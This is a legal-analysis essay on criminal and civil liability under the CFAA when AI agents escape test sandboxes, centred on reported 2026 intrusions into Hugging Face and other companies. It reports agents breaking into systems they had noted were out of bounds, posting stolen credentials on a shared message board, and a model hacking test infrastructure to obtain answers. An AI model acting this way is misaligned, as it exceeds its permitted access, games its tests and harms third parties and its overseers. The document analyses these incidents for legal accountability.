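The same doctrine applies to human helpers, whom lawyers call innocent agents. In another of the textbook's examples, a man tells an acquaintance that the lawnmower on a neighbour's lawn is his and asks the acquaintance to bring it over. The acquaintance believes him and so commits no theft. The man who lied is guilty of theft, as if he had taken the mower himself.

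This treatment doesn't work for some crimes because only a particular kind of person can commit them. Perjury, for example, requires a witness under oath, and someone who tricks a witness into giving false evidence has sworn no oath. Hacking has no such restriction, because anyone, including a company, can enter a computer without permission.

The federal version of the doctrine is 18 U.S.C. 2(b), which applies to federal crimes generally, including those in the CFAA. It punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal crime if that person or another had performed it directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020) explains that Congress added it in 1948 to make clear that a person can be guilty of a crime carried out by "an innocent agent or instrumentality".

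Section 2(b) suits AI agents better than section 2(a), the more familiar rule on aiding and abetting. Aiding and abetting requires two guilty parties, one who commits the crime and one who helps. Software cannot be guilty, so if only the agent could have committed the crime, there was no crime for a developer to aid. Section 2(b) requires only one guilty party, and its wording does not specify who or what must perform the act. A court could ask whether an employee would have committed a crime by sending the same commands to Hugging Face by hand, with the necessary intent, and the answer is plainly yes.

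The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.2 Aiding and Abetting (18 U.S.C. § 2(b))* covers a defendant who "puts in motion" an indispensable element of the offence. Launching an agent seems to fit that description. But the defendant must also have caused the act willfully and had the state of mind the underlying crime requires.

Suppose a manager gives a junior employee a program to run and says it updates a client's software, but she knows it copies files from a rival's server. The junior is innocent, and the manager is guilty under section 2(b). Now suppose the manager also believes the program updates the client's software, because a supplier gave her the wrong server address. The program copies the same files from the same server, but nobody has committed a crime under (a)(2), because nobody meant to enter the rival's server.

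Anthropic's case looks more like the second version. The man in the lawnmower example knows that the information he gives is false, but according to the company, the people who told Anthropic's models that they had no internet access believed it was true.

According to the textbook, a person who uses a dog or a human helper must likewise have the state of mind that the offence requires. All these rules attribute the software's act to a person, but they don't attribute a state of mind to that person. A prosecutor therefore could not establish an intentional intrusion by an employee by combining the employee's decision to start the test with the agent's written remark that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Treating the agent as the company's employee would be a different approach, with its own difficulties.

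Section 2(b) is of little help to victims who want to sue. The Congressional Research Service notes that helping someone break a federal criminal law creates no civil liability unless Congress has expressly said so. Hugging Face would have to base its claim on the CFAA's own wording or on state law.

### Does the agent's choice break the chain?

A defence lawyer could argue that the developer did not cause the break-in, so even a guilty state of mind would not be enough to convict. Under the law of causation, a later person's free and deliberate act can relieve an earlier person of responsibility. If a builder leaves a ladder against a house and a burglar climbs it, the burglar is responsible for the burglary. On this view, OpenAI's agents resemble the burglar, because they had a task and a rule about how to do it, and they went elsewhere for reasons nobody had given them.

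The innocent-agent doctrine also involves causation. Williams (1992) argued in *Innocent Agency and Causation* that the two belong together. *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code*, another chapter of the textbook, explains that under the Code a defendant must actually have caused the innocent party to do the forbidden act. The Code also uses the word "person" for the innocent party, so in states that follow its wording, a prosecutor would probably do better to call the software an instrument.

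*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) shows how far the defence could reach with a hypothetical user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user's request was lawful and general, the software made the choices that broke the law, and the software cannot be sued. Everyone who built or used it could then avoid liability by pointing to its independence. The paper regards this as a defect in the law. It proposes that courts examine what goals a system pursued, what consequences it could predict and what safeguards it had, and treat the findings as evidence about the choices of the people behind it.

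A developer's arguments about access and causation are hard to reconcile. The developer would describe the agent as a mere tool in a user's hands when arguing about access, but would need to treat it as something like a free person when arguing about causation. The Ninth Circuit has said that an agent is not a person under the CFAA, and a tool does not make free and deliberate choices as a burglar does.

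Behavior that nobody could have expected from a tool might still break the chain of causation, so the argument depends largely on what was foreseeable. Anthropic had told its models to attack and set no limit on where to look, so it is hardly surprising that one of them attacked a real company whose web address matched the one in the exercise. OpenAI's agents departed further from their instructions. But OpenAI had asked for break-ins, and after the alarm of 27 June some kind of escape was foreseeable, even if an attack on Hugging Face in particular was not.

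Winning that argument would not be enough to convict, because a break-in can be foreseeable without being intended. *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, an article on Mondaq, predicts that prosecutors will struggle to find anyone culpable when an AI agent commits the misconduct, and suggests that they may turn to civil statutes instead.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

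California has already barred the simplest version of this defence in civil cases. *AB 316*, which the governor signed in October 2025, added *section 1714.46* to the state's Civil Code from January 2026. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The statute is in the Civil Code and protects a "plaintiff", the person who brings a civil suit, and a criminal prosecution has no plaintiff. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a press release from the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, likewise describes it as binding "civil defendants". A developer on trial for a crime in California could therefore still argue that its agent acted alone. A state legislature also cannot change what a claimant must prove under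 the federal CFAA.

AB 316 bars the defense that an AI acted on its own, but the plaintiff must still prove every part of the claim. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI under section 502, it would still have to show that OpenAI knowingly accessed its computers or caused the access. AB 316 would not have helped Amazon against Perplexity either. Perplexity won because the court decided that the customer had accessed the store, so Perplexity did not need to argue that the Assistant had acted on its own.

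Even in a negligence suit, the ban still allows defendants to present evidence about causation and foreseeability. OpenAI could not tell a Californian jury that the agents were responsible and the company was not, but it could use much the same facts to argue that no careful developer would have expected agents to find unknown flaws in the package server and then attack a third company. The statute also lets defendants argue that others were at fault. Anthropic could ask a jury to put part of the blame on Irregular for the misunderstanding about internet access, and OpenAI could try the same with the company whose package server contained the flaws.

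## Can a developer intend or know of an intrusion that nobody ordered?

The public evidence about the 2026 intrusions probably does not show that a developer intended or knew of them. Most CFAA offences require someone to have meant to enter another person's computer, and nothing published shows that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic did. But courts can treat a defendant who was practically certain of a result much like one who intended it, and a defendant who took steps to avoid learning of it much like one who knew. A developer's legal position also gets worse each time an agent escapes.

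### What Robert Morris meant to do

The nearest precedent is the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Morris* (1991), which concerned a self-spreading program that also did things its author had not planned. Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote the "worm" in 1988 to show how poor the security of computer networks was. According to the court, it could get into a machine by exploiting bugs in two common programs, abusing a feature that let users of one computer onto another without a password, or guessing passwords.

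Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing. It checked whether a computer already had a copy and normally moved on if it did. Other programmers could have blocked the worm by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. This was far too often, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

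The Act then punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby causes damage. Morris argued that he had not intended any damage. The court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access and upheld his conviction. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The decision is useful to a prosecutor because Morris was convicted even though he did not pick the machines one by one or steer the worm after releasing it. His attempt to stop it did not protect him either. When he saw what was happening, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but they arrived too late because the network was clogged.

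The Morris case helps prosecutors less against a developer, because Morris never disputed that he meant the worm to enter other people's computers. OpenAI's agents had instructions to attack targets that OpenAI supplied, inside "what they thought was a sealed sandbox" (a closed test area), according to the legal news site Above the Law. If Morris had only wanted to try the worm on two machines in his own office, and a colleague had left a network cable plugged in, the same computers would have crashed, but the government could not have proved that he meant to enter them.

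The court's reasoning is even less helpful to a prosecutor than its holding. The judges looked at why Congress, in 1986, replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in (a)(2), the offence that best fits the Hugging Face break-in. A Senate committee had explained that it did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Government lawyers relied on this history to argue that the stricter standard for access would protect someone who stumbled into another person's files, and a careless developer could cite that argument in defence. The holding matters less than it did, because Congress has since split (a)(5) into three offences, only two of which require any state of mind about the damage.

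There is little other case law on this question. Kerr observed in an older article in the *New York University Law Review* that defendants had disputed the mental element only in damage cases, where they admitted entering without permission but denied meaning any harm. A developer would instead argue that it never meant to enter.

Kerr also noted that most of these laws require knowledge of both the access and the lack of permission. The second requirement matters in Anthropic's cases. The people who set up the exercises told a model to attack a named company, and a real company turned out to have a matching web address, so a prosecutor could say that they intended an attack on that company. But they believed that the company was fictional and the network closed, and someone who thinks they are attacking their own practice target does not know that they lack permission.

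### Replacing "agent" with "employee"

At a Senate hearing in late September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested taking any of the long accounts of what happened at OpenAI and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Johnson quotes Ohm as saying that the result "would read like a criminal indictment" that included the defendant's own confession. Similarly, the historian Jill Lepore (2026) writes in *Is A.I. Above the Law?* that what the agents did would probably have been a felony if humans had done it.

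Ohm's comparison describes the acts fairly, but it changes the fact most in dispute, which is whether any person had a guilty state of mind. An employee who wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds and then broke in would have had one, and a court could then ask whether it counted as the company's. An agent that writes the same words is not a person in law, so a court has no guilty person to start from. The comparison is therefore more useful as a criticism of the law than as a guide to what prosecutors can prove under it.

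Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official who specialises in cybersecurity law, raised roughly this objection in an Associated Press report, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). He pointed out that the Act repeatedly uses the words "knowingly" and "intentionally" and that nobody appears to have told the agents to enter another network. He said that even if an agent does something intentionally, it will be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

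Raj also called it "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies were trying to hack anyone, because that was not their purpose. That is true on the public evidence, but it leaves open whether someone can be guilty of intending an entry they would have preferred to avoid.

The programmer mortoray (2026), in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, thinks the companies' engineering decisions already prove intent. The companies choose what text a model learns from, which answers to reward, what tools it has and how it connects to the internet. The companies involved have also advertised models that can analyse security, which includes finding ways to break in. On this view, the hacks were a foreseeable result of deliberate choices. OpenAI's decision to train its research model for persistence and teamwork would be a good example of such a choice.

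These choices show that the companies meant to build systems that could hack, but not that anyone meant a system to hack Hugging Face. Similarly, a carmaker that designs a very fast car does not intend its test driver to crash it into a shop.

Mortoray adds that intent carries over if someone tries to hack one system and ends up in another. Under a similar rule in criminal law, a man who shoots at one person and kills another is guilty of murder. But a man who shoots at a paper target on a firing range and hits a passer-by is not, because he didn't intend to kill anyone. OpenAI's staff were closer to the man on the range, because they told agents to attack practice targets that the company was entitled to attack.

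Leonard Bailey, the former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit who would not bring a CFAA charge over these intrusions, doubts that changing the Act would solve the problem. He told Johnson that statutes of this kind are supposed to be "technology neutral", so it is unclear whether a version written for AI agents would help. Sokhansanj (2026) is more open to legislation. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, he writes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. The history in *Morris* supports his description of the law. Congress strengthened the intent requirement in 1986 to protect people who got into other people's computers by accident, so a court would be slow to remove it for developers.

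### Being practically certain

Criminal courts have traditionally said that a person intends a result if they want it or are practically certain that their conduct will cause it. A man who burns rubbish against his neighbour's fence, knowing that the fence will burn, intends to burn it even if he regrets the damage. A developer would likewise intend an intrusion if it launched an agent while practically certain that the agent would enter a stranger's computer.

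The defence would reply that the Model Penal Code calls this state of mind knowledge and ranks it below purpose, and that Congress removed the word "knowingly" from (a)(2). The Senate committee wanted to focus on people who showed "a clear intent to enter" other people's files. But its concern was about people who got in by accident. A court would probably find that someone who starts a program knowing it will break into other people's computers acted intentionally. No court has yet had to decide this for an AI agent.

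How certain a developer must be is harder to say, because it may run the same test thousands of times. Anthropic found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If it repeated all the runs under the same conditions, and each run was independent, the chance of at least one more intrusion would be above 99 per cent. Four of the six runs hit the same company, and counting those four as one event lowers the chance to about 95 per cent. Either way, a developer that knew these figures could expect an intrusion over the full set of runs, even though each of its engineers could honestly say that one was very unlikely in the next run.

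A prosecutor should not rely too heavily on this arithmetic. A firm that builds skyscrapers may be almost sure from accident statistics that a worker will get hurt, but nobody says that it injures workers intentionally. The arithmetic also assumes that conditions stay the same. Anthropic's runs went wrong because its staff wrongly believed that the models had no internet access, and a company that knew its true rate of intrusions would also have learned about the connection. The argument would be much stronger if agents entered outside systems in most runs of a test and the developer ran it again without changing anything.

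By OpenAI's figures, more than 90 per cent of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. That looks damning, but OpenAI learned it only afterwards, and nothing public shows that anyone there expected anything like it when testing resumed on 7 July.

### Choosing not to find out

Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact that one believes is probably true. In the leading case, SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning that it had copied the design. The lawyer found none, and Pentalpha began selling the fryers to an American company.

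SEB sued, and Pentalpha said that it had not known about the patent. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) that a jury could find that it had blinded itself, which was as good as knowledge. Justice Alito's opinion set two requirements:

- the defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists
- the defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it

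Alito wrote that these requirements put wilful blindness above recklessness, because a reckless person "merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk". The lower court was wrong to accept a "known risk" and deliberate indifference to it as enough. But Pentalpha had done more than ignore a known risk. The Court could think of no reason for Pentalpha to keep information from its own lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

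Although this was a civil case about patents, the doctrine comes from criminal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the decision could set the standard for all federal crimes that require knowledge. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected to this because the Court had not heard from criminal defence lawyers. He also argued that "willful blindness is not knowledge", because a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it is false.

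Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that wilful blindness could become important if an organisation uses very capable agents while deliberately avoiding questions about how they get their results. Deliberate avoidance would be hard to prove. OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on the hacking tests, and the staff on call on 27 June did not stop the run. If OpenAI left the monitors off because of cost or habit, or the staff misjudged the alarm, they may have been negligent or even reckless. To prove wilful blindness, a prosecutor would need something like a message telling staff not to read the transcripts because discovering a break-in would delay a product.

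The Model Penal Code's version of willful blindness also makes an exception for someone who actually believes that the fact in question does not exist. An engineer who sincerely thought that the test network was closed would qualify for that exception, however poor her reasons. Anthropic also sought the truth rather than avoiding it in late July, when it searched its own records for intrusions.

OpenAI's conduct since July may be more useful to a prosecutor in a future case. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that cites reports that the company restricted independent auditing of the failures and says that changes to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, made it harder to audit. A company that learns that its agents stray and then makes them harder to monitor is moving towards willful blindness. But the letter also says that OpenAI appears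 to be putting performance and profit first (Capitol Releases, 2026). If that was its reason for the changes, a prosecutor would have trouble showing that it made them to avoid finding out what its agents were doing.

Wilful blindness also has a legal limit, because it can substitute for knowledge but the access offences require intent. A prosecutor could use the doctrine to prove that an engineer knew a connection was open or that an agent was already inside someone's network, but would still have to persuade a jury that she meant the agent to enter or to carry on.

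### After the first incidents

The lawyer Elimu Kajunju thinks that developers can no longer plead ignorance, except for the first organisation to have such an incident. Kajunju told Johnson that after a second, third or fourth incident, another one is "at a minimum knowing".

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute as having disclosed serious failures to contain their agents by 24 August. Google disclosed a similar failure in September. The British institute's case was an especially clear warning. According to Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, a model there tried to break into the institute's own testing systems to find the answers to an impossible test, much as OpenAI's agents did on a larger scale.

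A criminal court, though, would ask what the defendant knew when the agent broke in, and Justice Department policy directs prosecutors to prove awareness "at the time of the defendant's conduct". The disclosure dates don't establish this, because the fourth incident to be disclosed may have happened first. Anthropic's first intrusion happened in April, but the company didn't find it until July. Kajunju's argument therefore applies mainly to tests that developers have run since late July, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures.

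It could apply earlier to a company that had its own warnings. OpenAI had seen an agent reach the internet in May and had investigated an alarm in June. Blumenthal's letter also quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". That seems to conflict with OpenAI's description of the July attack as "unprecedented", but "related incidents" could mean anything from agents cheating on a test to agents entering other companies' systems, and a prosecutor would need to know which.

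Even after repeated warnings, a company may know only that its agents can escape. Jack Nelson, deputy general counsel at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who keeps a tiger in a cage without a lock, though he stopped short of saying that the models are such tigers. The owner is responsible if the tiger mauls a neighbour. A second mauling would make him look far worse, but it would not prove that he wanted the tiger to attack or was practically certain that it would.

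For a crime of knowledge or intent, the jury has to decide what the defendant actually foresaw, whereas negligence law asks what a careful developer would have foreseen. Alston & Bird's lawyers blur this distinction when they suggest that a court might ask whether an intrusion was "sufficiently foreseeable" to satisfy the Act's mental element. Past incidents are evidence of what the defendant foresaw, and they are more persuasive the more closely the next test resembles the last one that went wrong. They are less persuasive if the developer has since fixed the cause, or thinks it has.

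### Disabled safeguards and recklessness

OpenAI's critics mostly accuse it of carelessness or recklessness. Axios (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley called it "reckless" for not acting more drastically once researchers knew that agents had gone rogue. Representative Casar's office (2026) published a letter saying that OpenAI's answers to his questions revealed "improper sandboxing". If a prosecutor used that as evidence, the defence would point out that building a sandbox, even badly, is an attempt to keep agents in.

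Michael Zweiback, who once led the cyber and intellectual property section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent got loose and did substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Zweiback is right that they have discretion, but they would still have to prove every element of the offense, and even (a)(5)(B), which covers recklessly caused damage, requires that the access be intentional.

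Disabling a model's safeguards does not supply the missing intent, because that subsection applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization". Cohen and colleagues quote this wording, but they base their theory of liability under the subsection on the disabling of safeguards.

Disabling safeguards may not even be reckless. A model that refused to hack could not have taken OpenAI's test, and measuring how dangerous a model is can be a good reason to turn off its filters. The filters were also separate from the network restrictions that were supposed to keep the agents in. Turning off the filters would be much better evidence of recklessness if the developer knew that the network restrictions were weak.

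Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks they considered before reducing safeguards, because a documented analysis can be a defence to a claim of recklessness. The same record can also be the prosecution's strongest evidence. If someone writes in a memo that agents may escape through the package server, the memo proves that its author saw the risk, and it helps the defence only if someone then responded sensibly.

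### One escape in three versions

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a small AI company tests a hacking agent on a practice server. The agent gets out and breaks into a ferry company's booking system, where it copies the passenger list and deletes some files. The system is down for a day. The engineer had no permission to access the ferry company's computers, and the agent obtained information and caused damage. If a court treats the engineer, who launched the agent, as the person who accessed the computers, whether she has committed a crime under (a)(2)(C) or (a)(5)(B) depends on her state of mind.

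In the first version, no agent at the company has ever escaped. The engineer has checked the network and told the agent to attack only the practice server. She did not mean it to enter the ferry company's system, did not expect it to and did not avoid finding out whether it would. She has committed neither offence under the Act, though the ferry company may have a negligence claim if her check was sloppy.

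In the second version, another agent escaped a month earlier and reached the internet, though it broke into nothing. The engineer closed the hole and started a new test. Two days in, an alarm shows traffic leaving the network. She thinks it is probably harmless and lets the test run. A jury could well find her reckless, since she saw a serious risk and had an easy way to stop it. She is still not guilty of either offence, because both require intentional access and she did not mean the agent to enter anyone's system.

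The second version would be much more dangerous for her if a colleague said that the traffic seemed to be going to a ferry company and offered to open the logs, and she told him to wait until the results were in because a break-in would force them to stop. She would then believe that an intrusion was highly probable and would have taken a deliberate step to avoid confirming it, which meets both requirements of *Global-Tech*. A prosecutor could argue that she intended every command the agent sent after that conversation, because she kept it running with what the law treats as knowledge of where it was. Her lawyer would answer that knowledge is not intent, but few juries would find that argument attractive. The commands sent before the conversation would remain outside the Act, so the case could depend on when the agent copied the list and deleted the files.

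In the third version, the engineer deliberately leaves the test connected to the internet because the agent needs to download software. She tells it to stay on the practice server. If agents strayed into other people's computers in two of the last hundred tests like this one, she is taking a risk, and the result is the same as in the original second version. If they did so in 95 of the last hundred and she has changed nothing, she is practically certain it will happen again. Her instruction is then little help to her, because she knows agents ignore it. A prosecutor would have a good case under (a)(2)(C), and also under (a)(5)(B) if she saw a serious risk of damage. She could not defend herself by saying she had never heard of the ferry company, since Morris did not know which computers his worm would enter either.

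OpenAI's test in July had features of both the second version and the third. Its staff knew that the package server connected the agents indirectly to the outside world, and they had already responded to one alarm. But OpenAI had meant the server only to fetch software, had repaired the flaw it knew about before restarting, and may have believed that this was enough. A prosecutor would look for messages from before 11 July saying that the agents were bound to get out again or were already in another company's systems.

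## How does the law decide what a company did and knew?

If an OpenAI employee wrote in early July that the agents were bound to get out again, the message would prove what that employee thought. To convict OpenAI, a prosecutor would also need a rule that attributes the employee's thoughts to the company. Federal law has such a rule, and it strongly favours prosecutors, but it works badly when no single employee had the whole guilty state of mind.

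### One guilty employee is enough

The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). Railways had to publish their rates and charge everyone the same. The New York Central's published rate for shipping sugar from New York to Detroit was usually 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers agreed to give a Detroit dealer refunds that lowered the rate to 18 cents, so that the dealer would not ship by water instead. A jury convicted the company and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy, on six counts. The court fined Pomeroy $1,000 a count and the railway $18,000 a count, which brought the railway's total to $108,000.

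The railway argued that the fine punished innocent shareholders for something neither they nor the board had authorised. The Court answered that employers already had to pay damages for wrongs employees committed in their work, even against express orders. It said it was going "only a step farther" by applying that principle to crime. The law could attribute to companies "the knowledge and purposes of their agents", meaning the people who act for them. The Court also reasoned that laws against secret refunds had been impossible to enforce while only individuals faced punishment and the railways kept the benefit.

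The statute in that case expressly attributed employees' acts to the railway, but federal courts have since applied the rule much more widely. Under the modern rule, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime while doing their job and at least partly to benefit the company. In *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, Hasnas (2010) argues that the decision was a serious mistake because guilt by association contradicts the ethical basis of criminal law, but concedes that federal courts have followed it consistently for a century.

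In a case against a developer, a prosecutor could easily meet two parts of the test, because the staff who ran the hacking tests were doing their jobs and the tests were for the company's benefit. OpenAI has said that the significance of the agents' message board was not apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response on 5 July. But an employee's rank doesn't matter under the federal rule, so if the on-call staff who traced the board on 27 June understood what it meant, the law treats the company as having understood it too. For many crimes, some states count only the intent of high-level officials, a rule Mukherjee and Chang call senior-officer attribution. OpenAI's statement would be much more useful as a defence there.

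A prosecutor would struggle to find an employee who committed the crime because, on the public evidence, nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic meant an agent to enter a stranger's computer. Without such an employee, the prosecutor has to argue that the company knew something that no individual in it knew.

### Adding up what employees know

The leading case for that argument is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with a single bundle of more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

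The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The jury convicted the bank on all 31 counts, although its co-defendants, McDonough and two former head tellers, went free. On appeal, the bank argued that the instruction let a jury convict it for poor internal communication. The First Circuit called the instruction "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide their knowledge among departments.

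The decision is narrower than this passage suggests. The judge let the jury add together what the bank's employees knew, but the offence also required the bank to have acted wilfully. For that, the jury had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference".

The government had evidence of both. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Other staff guessed he was a bookmaker and suspected he was avoiding the reporting rules. Branch managers and head tellers had already received a memo with instructions to add up a customer's transactions. The bank was convicted even though the head tellers were acquitted, because the jury could rely on the bank's indifference as an institution.

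The D.C. Circuit (2010) was much less willing to combine employees' knowledge in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*. The company (SAIC) advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactively contaminated material, and its contract required it to avoid and disclose conflicts of interest. SAIC was also working for businesses involved in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, a civil law against cheating the government. The trial judge told the jury to combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The jury found against SAIC, which faced about $6.5 million in tripled damages and penalties.

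The appeals court set that judgment aside and sent the case back. Under the instruction, the jury could have found that SAIC knowingly made false claims even if no employee knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had made reasonable efforts to find conflicts. Borrowing a phrase from an earlier case, the court objected to "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by people who might never have spoken to one another. The jury could still have found against SAIC from what individual employees knew.

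The D.C. Circuit gave two reasons for not following the bank case. First, the intent in that case had depended on particular employees. Second, the False Claims Act already covers companies that leave their departments uninformed, because it treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge. If a contractor's structure kept it from learning the truth, a claimant can use that structure as evidence of either.

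Neither decision binds a federal court in California, and neither concerned hacking. The D.C. Circuit's caution is probably the better guide to a CFAA case, because the First Circuit relied on decisions about regulatory statutes when it accepted indifference as wilfulness, and it is harder to show that a company "intentionally accesses" a computer by proving indifference.

### Three teams and one test

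Suppose an AI laboratory tests an agent's hacking ability on a supposedly closed network. The network team knows that an update server links the network to the outside world. The safety team knows that agents escaped from an earlier test. The evaluation team has switched off the model's safeguards so it will attempt the tasks. The teams haven't shared this information with each other. The agent escapes and copies customer records from a chain of garden centres.

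| Rule | What the company knows | What this gives a prosecutor or claimant |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Central* | Each fact separately, but no employee saw the danger they created together | Nothing, unless one employee had the whole guilty state of mind |
| Senior-officer attribution | Only what senior officials knew, which may be none of the three facts | Nothing, unless a senior official had that state of mind |
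| *Bank of New England* | All three facts together: an unrestricted hacking agent is running on a network with a way out, and agents have escaped before | Strong evidence that the company knew of a serious risk, but wilfulness needs separate proof |
| *Science Applications* | Three innocent facts that a jury may not combine into guilty knowledge | Nothing from adding them up, but keeping the teams apart may be evidence of deliberate ignorance or recklessness |

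Even the *Bank of New England* rule isn't enough for a prosecutor to prove a CFAA access offence. The combined facts show that the agent might get out, but not that anyone meant it to enter the garden centres' computers or knew that it had.

Adding up employees' knowledge would matter more if the facts they separately knew were about the break-in itself. Suppose a network engineer sees the agent sending commands to an unfamiliar address and assumes they are part of the test. A colleague in another department knows the address belongs to the garden centres and that the laboratory has no business there. Under the First Circuit's reasoning, the company knows that its agent is inside a stranger's computers, but under the D.C. Circuit's it does not. Even under the First Circuit's reasoning, a prosecutor would have to prove intent, and neither employee meant the intrusion to happen or continue.

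OpenAI's position on 7 July was closer to the original example, with more facts to combine. Various staff had dealt with the May sightings, the June alarm and the compromised package server, and the people running the test knew that the filters were off. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) summarised this history as a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Together, these facts make restarting the test look reckless, but none of them is evidence of a plan to enter Hugging Face.

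### Could the AI agent be the guilty employee?

If courts treated the AI agent as an employee, a prosecutor could make the case without finding a guilty human. The transcripts would then provide evidence of the required state of mind, because they show that an agent working on OpenAI's task noted that Hugging Face was out of bounds and broke in anyway. OpenAI could not easily rely on its instructions to the agents, because the principle behind *New York Central* covers employees who disobey orders. It could argue that the attack brought it no benefit, but the agents were trying to do well on a test that OpenAI had set.

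In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues that an algorithm should count as a company's employee for liability purposes if the company exercises substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. Otherwise, companies could escape responsibility by replacing people with software. OpenAI's research model would be a strong candidate, since the company trained it, ran it and kept it for internal use.

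*The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), an earlier article by Diamantis, argues that the law must sometimes treat a company as knowing what is stored on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. In the Hugging Face case, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents posted Hugging Face credentials on their message board at 05:04 UTC on 11 July, 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak. The board was on OpenAI's own package server. If the law treats a company as knowing whatever its servers contain, OpenAI knew about the break-in nine days before its staff made the connection.

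A court would hesitate to accept that result, because a company that keeps detailed logs would then "know" almost everything that had happened on its machines, even if nobody had read the logs. Knowledge would no longer distinguish a company that ignored a warning from one that never saw it.

Treating the agent as an employee has a more basic problem under existing law. *New York Central* lets courts attribute a person's guilt to a company, but the Ninth Circuit has described an AI agent as a tool under the CFAA. *Law-Following AI* (2025) points out that the law is directed at humans, so an animal can act but cannot break the law. The article proposes making AI agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties but no rights or legal personhood. It also anticipates the objection that this treats software too much like a human. If Congress created such a category, a court would at least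 have a lawbreaker whose conduct it could attribute to the company.

Hasnas's objection to corporate guilt would then be stronger than it was in the 1909 railway case. The railway's managers had deliberately given an illegal refund, whereas a developer could be guilty of intentional hacking even though no human intended to hack anything. A supporter of Diamantis's proposal could answer that the developer was best placed to train and contain the agent. That is a good reason to make the developer pay for the damage, but a weaker reason to convict it of a crime that requires intent.

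*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) suggests that an algorithm's intent would not prove the same intent in the person responsible for it, but might be useful evidence of that person's state of mind. For example, Sabin reports that during one OpenAI training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and that some received rewards after doing so. If staff saw this and left the rewards in place, the agents' behaviour is evidence of what those people accepted, but if nobody looked, it is mainly evidence of carelessness.

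*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) offers a way to hold a company responsible without treating software as a person. It uses an Australian idea called "systems intentionality", which lets a court infer a company's state of mind from how it organises its work. A company with a poor safety culture and no proper testing process could count as reckless even if none of its employees did. Applying this approach to AI would require changes to civil and criminal law, according to the paper. The approach fits the 2026 evidence better than the employee model does, but recklessness still would not satisfy the CFAA's access requirement.

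### Where a laboratory's knowledge is

Under current law, then, a case depends on what people knew, and at a large AI laboratory that knowledge is spread among many people, some of whom may work for another company. If the staff of Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, knew that the internet connection was open and Anthropic's staff knew what the models would try to do, a prosecutor would have to combine knowledge from two companies. Neither appeals court considered that situation. The prosecutor might argue that Irregular was Anthropic's agent in the legal sense, so what its staff learned on the job counted as Anthropic's knowledge.

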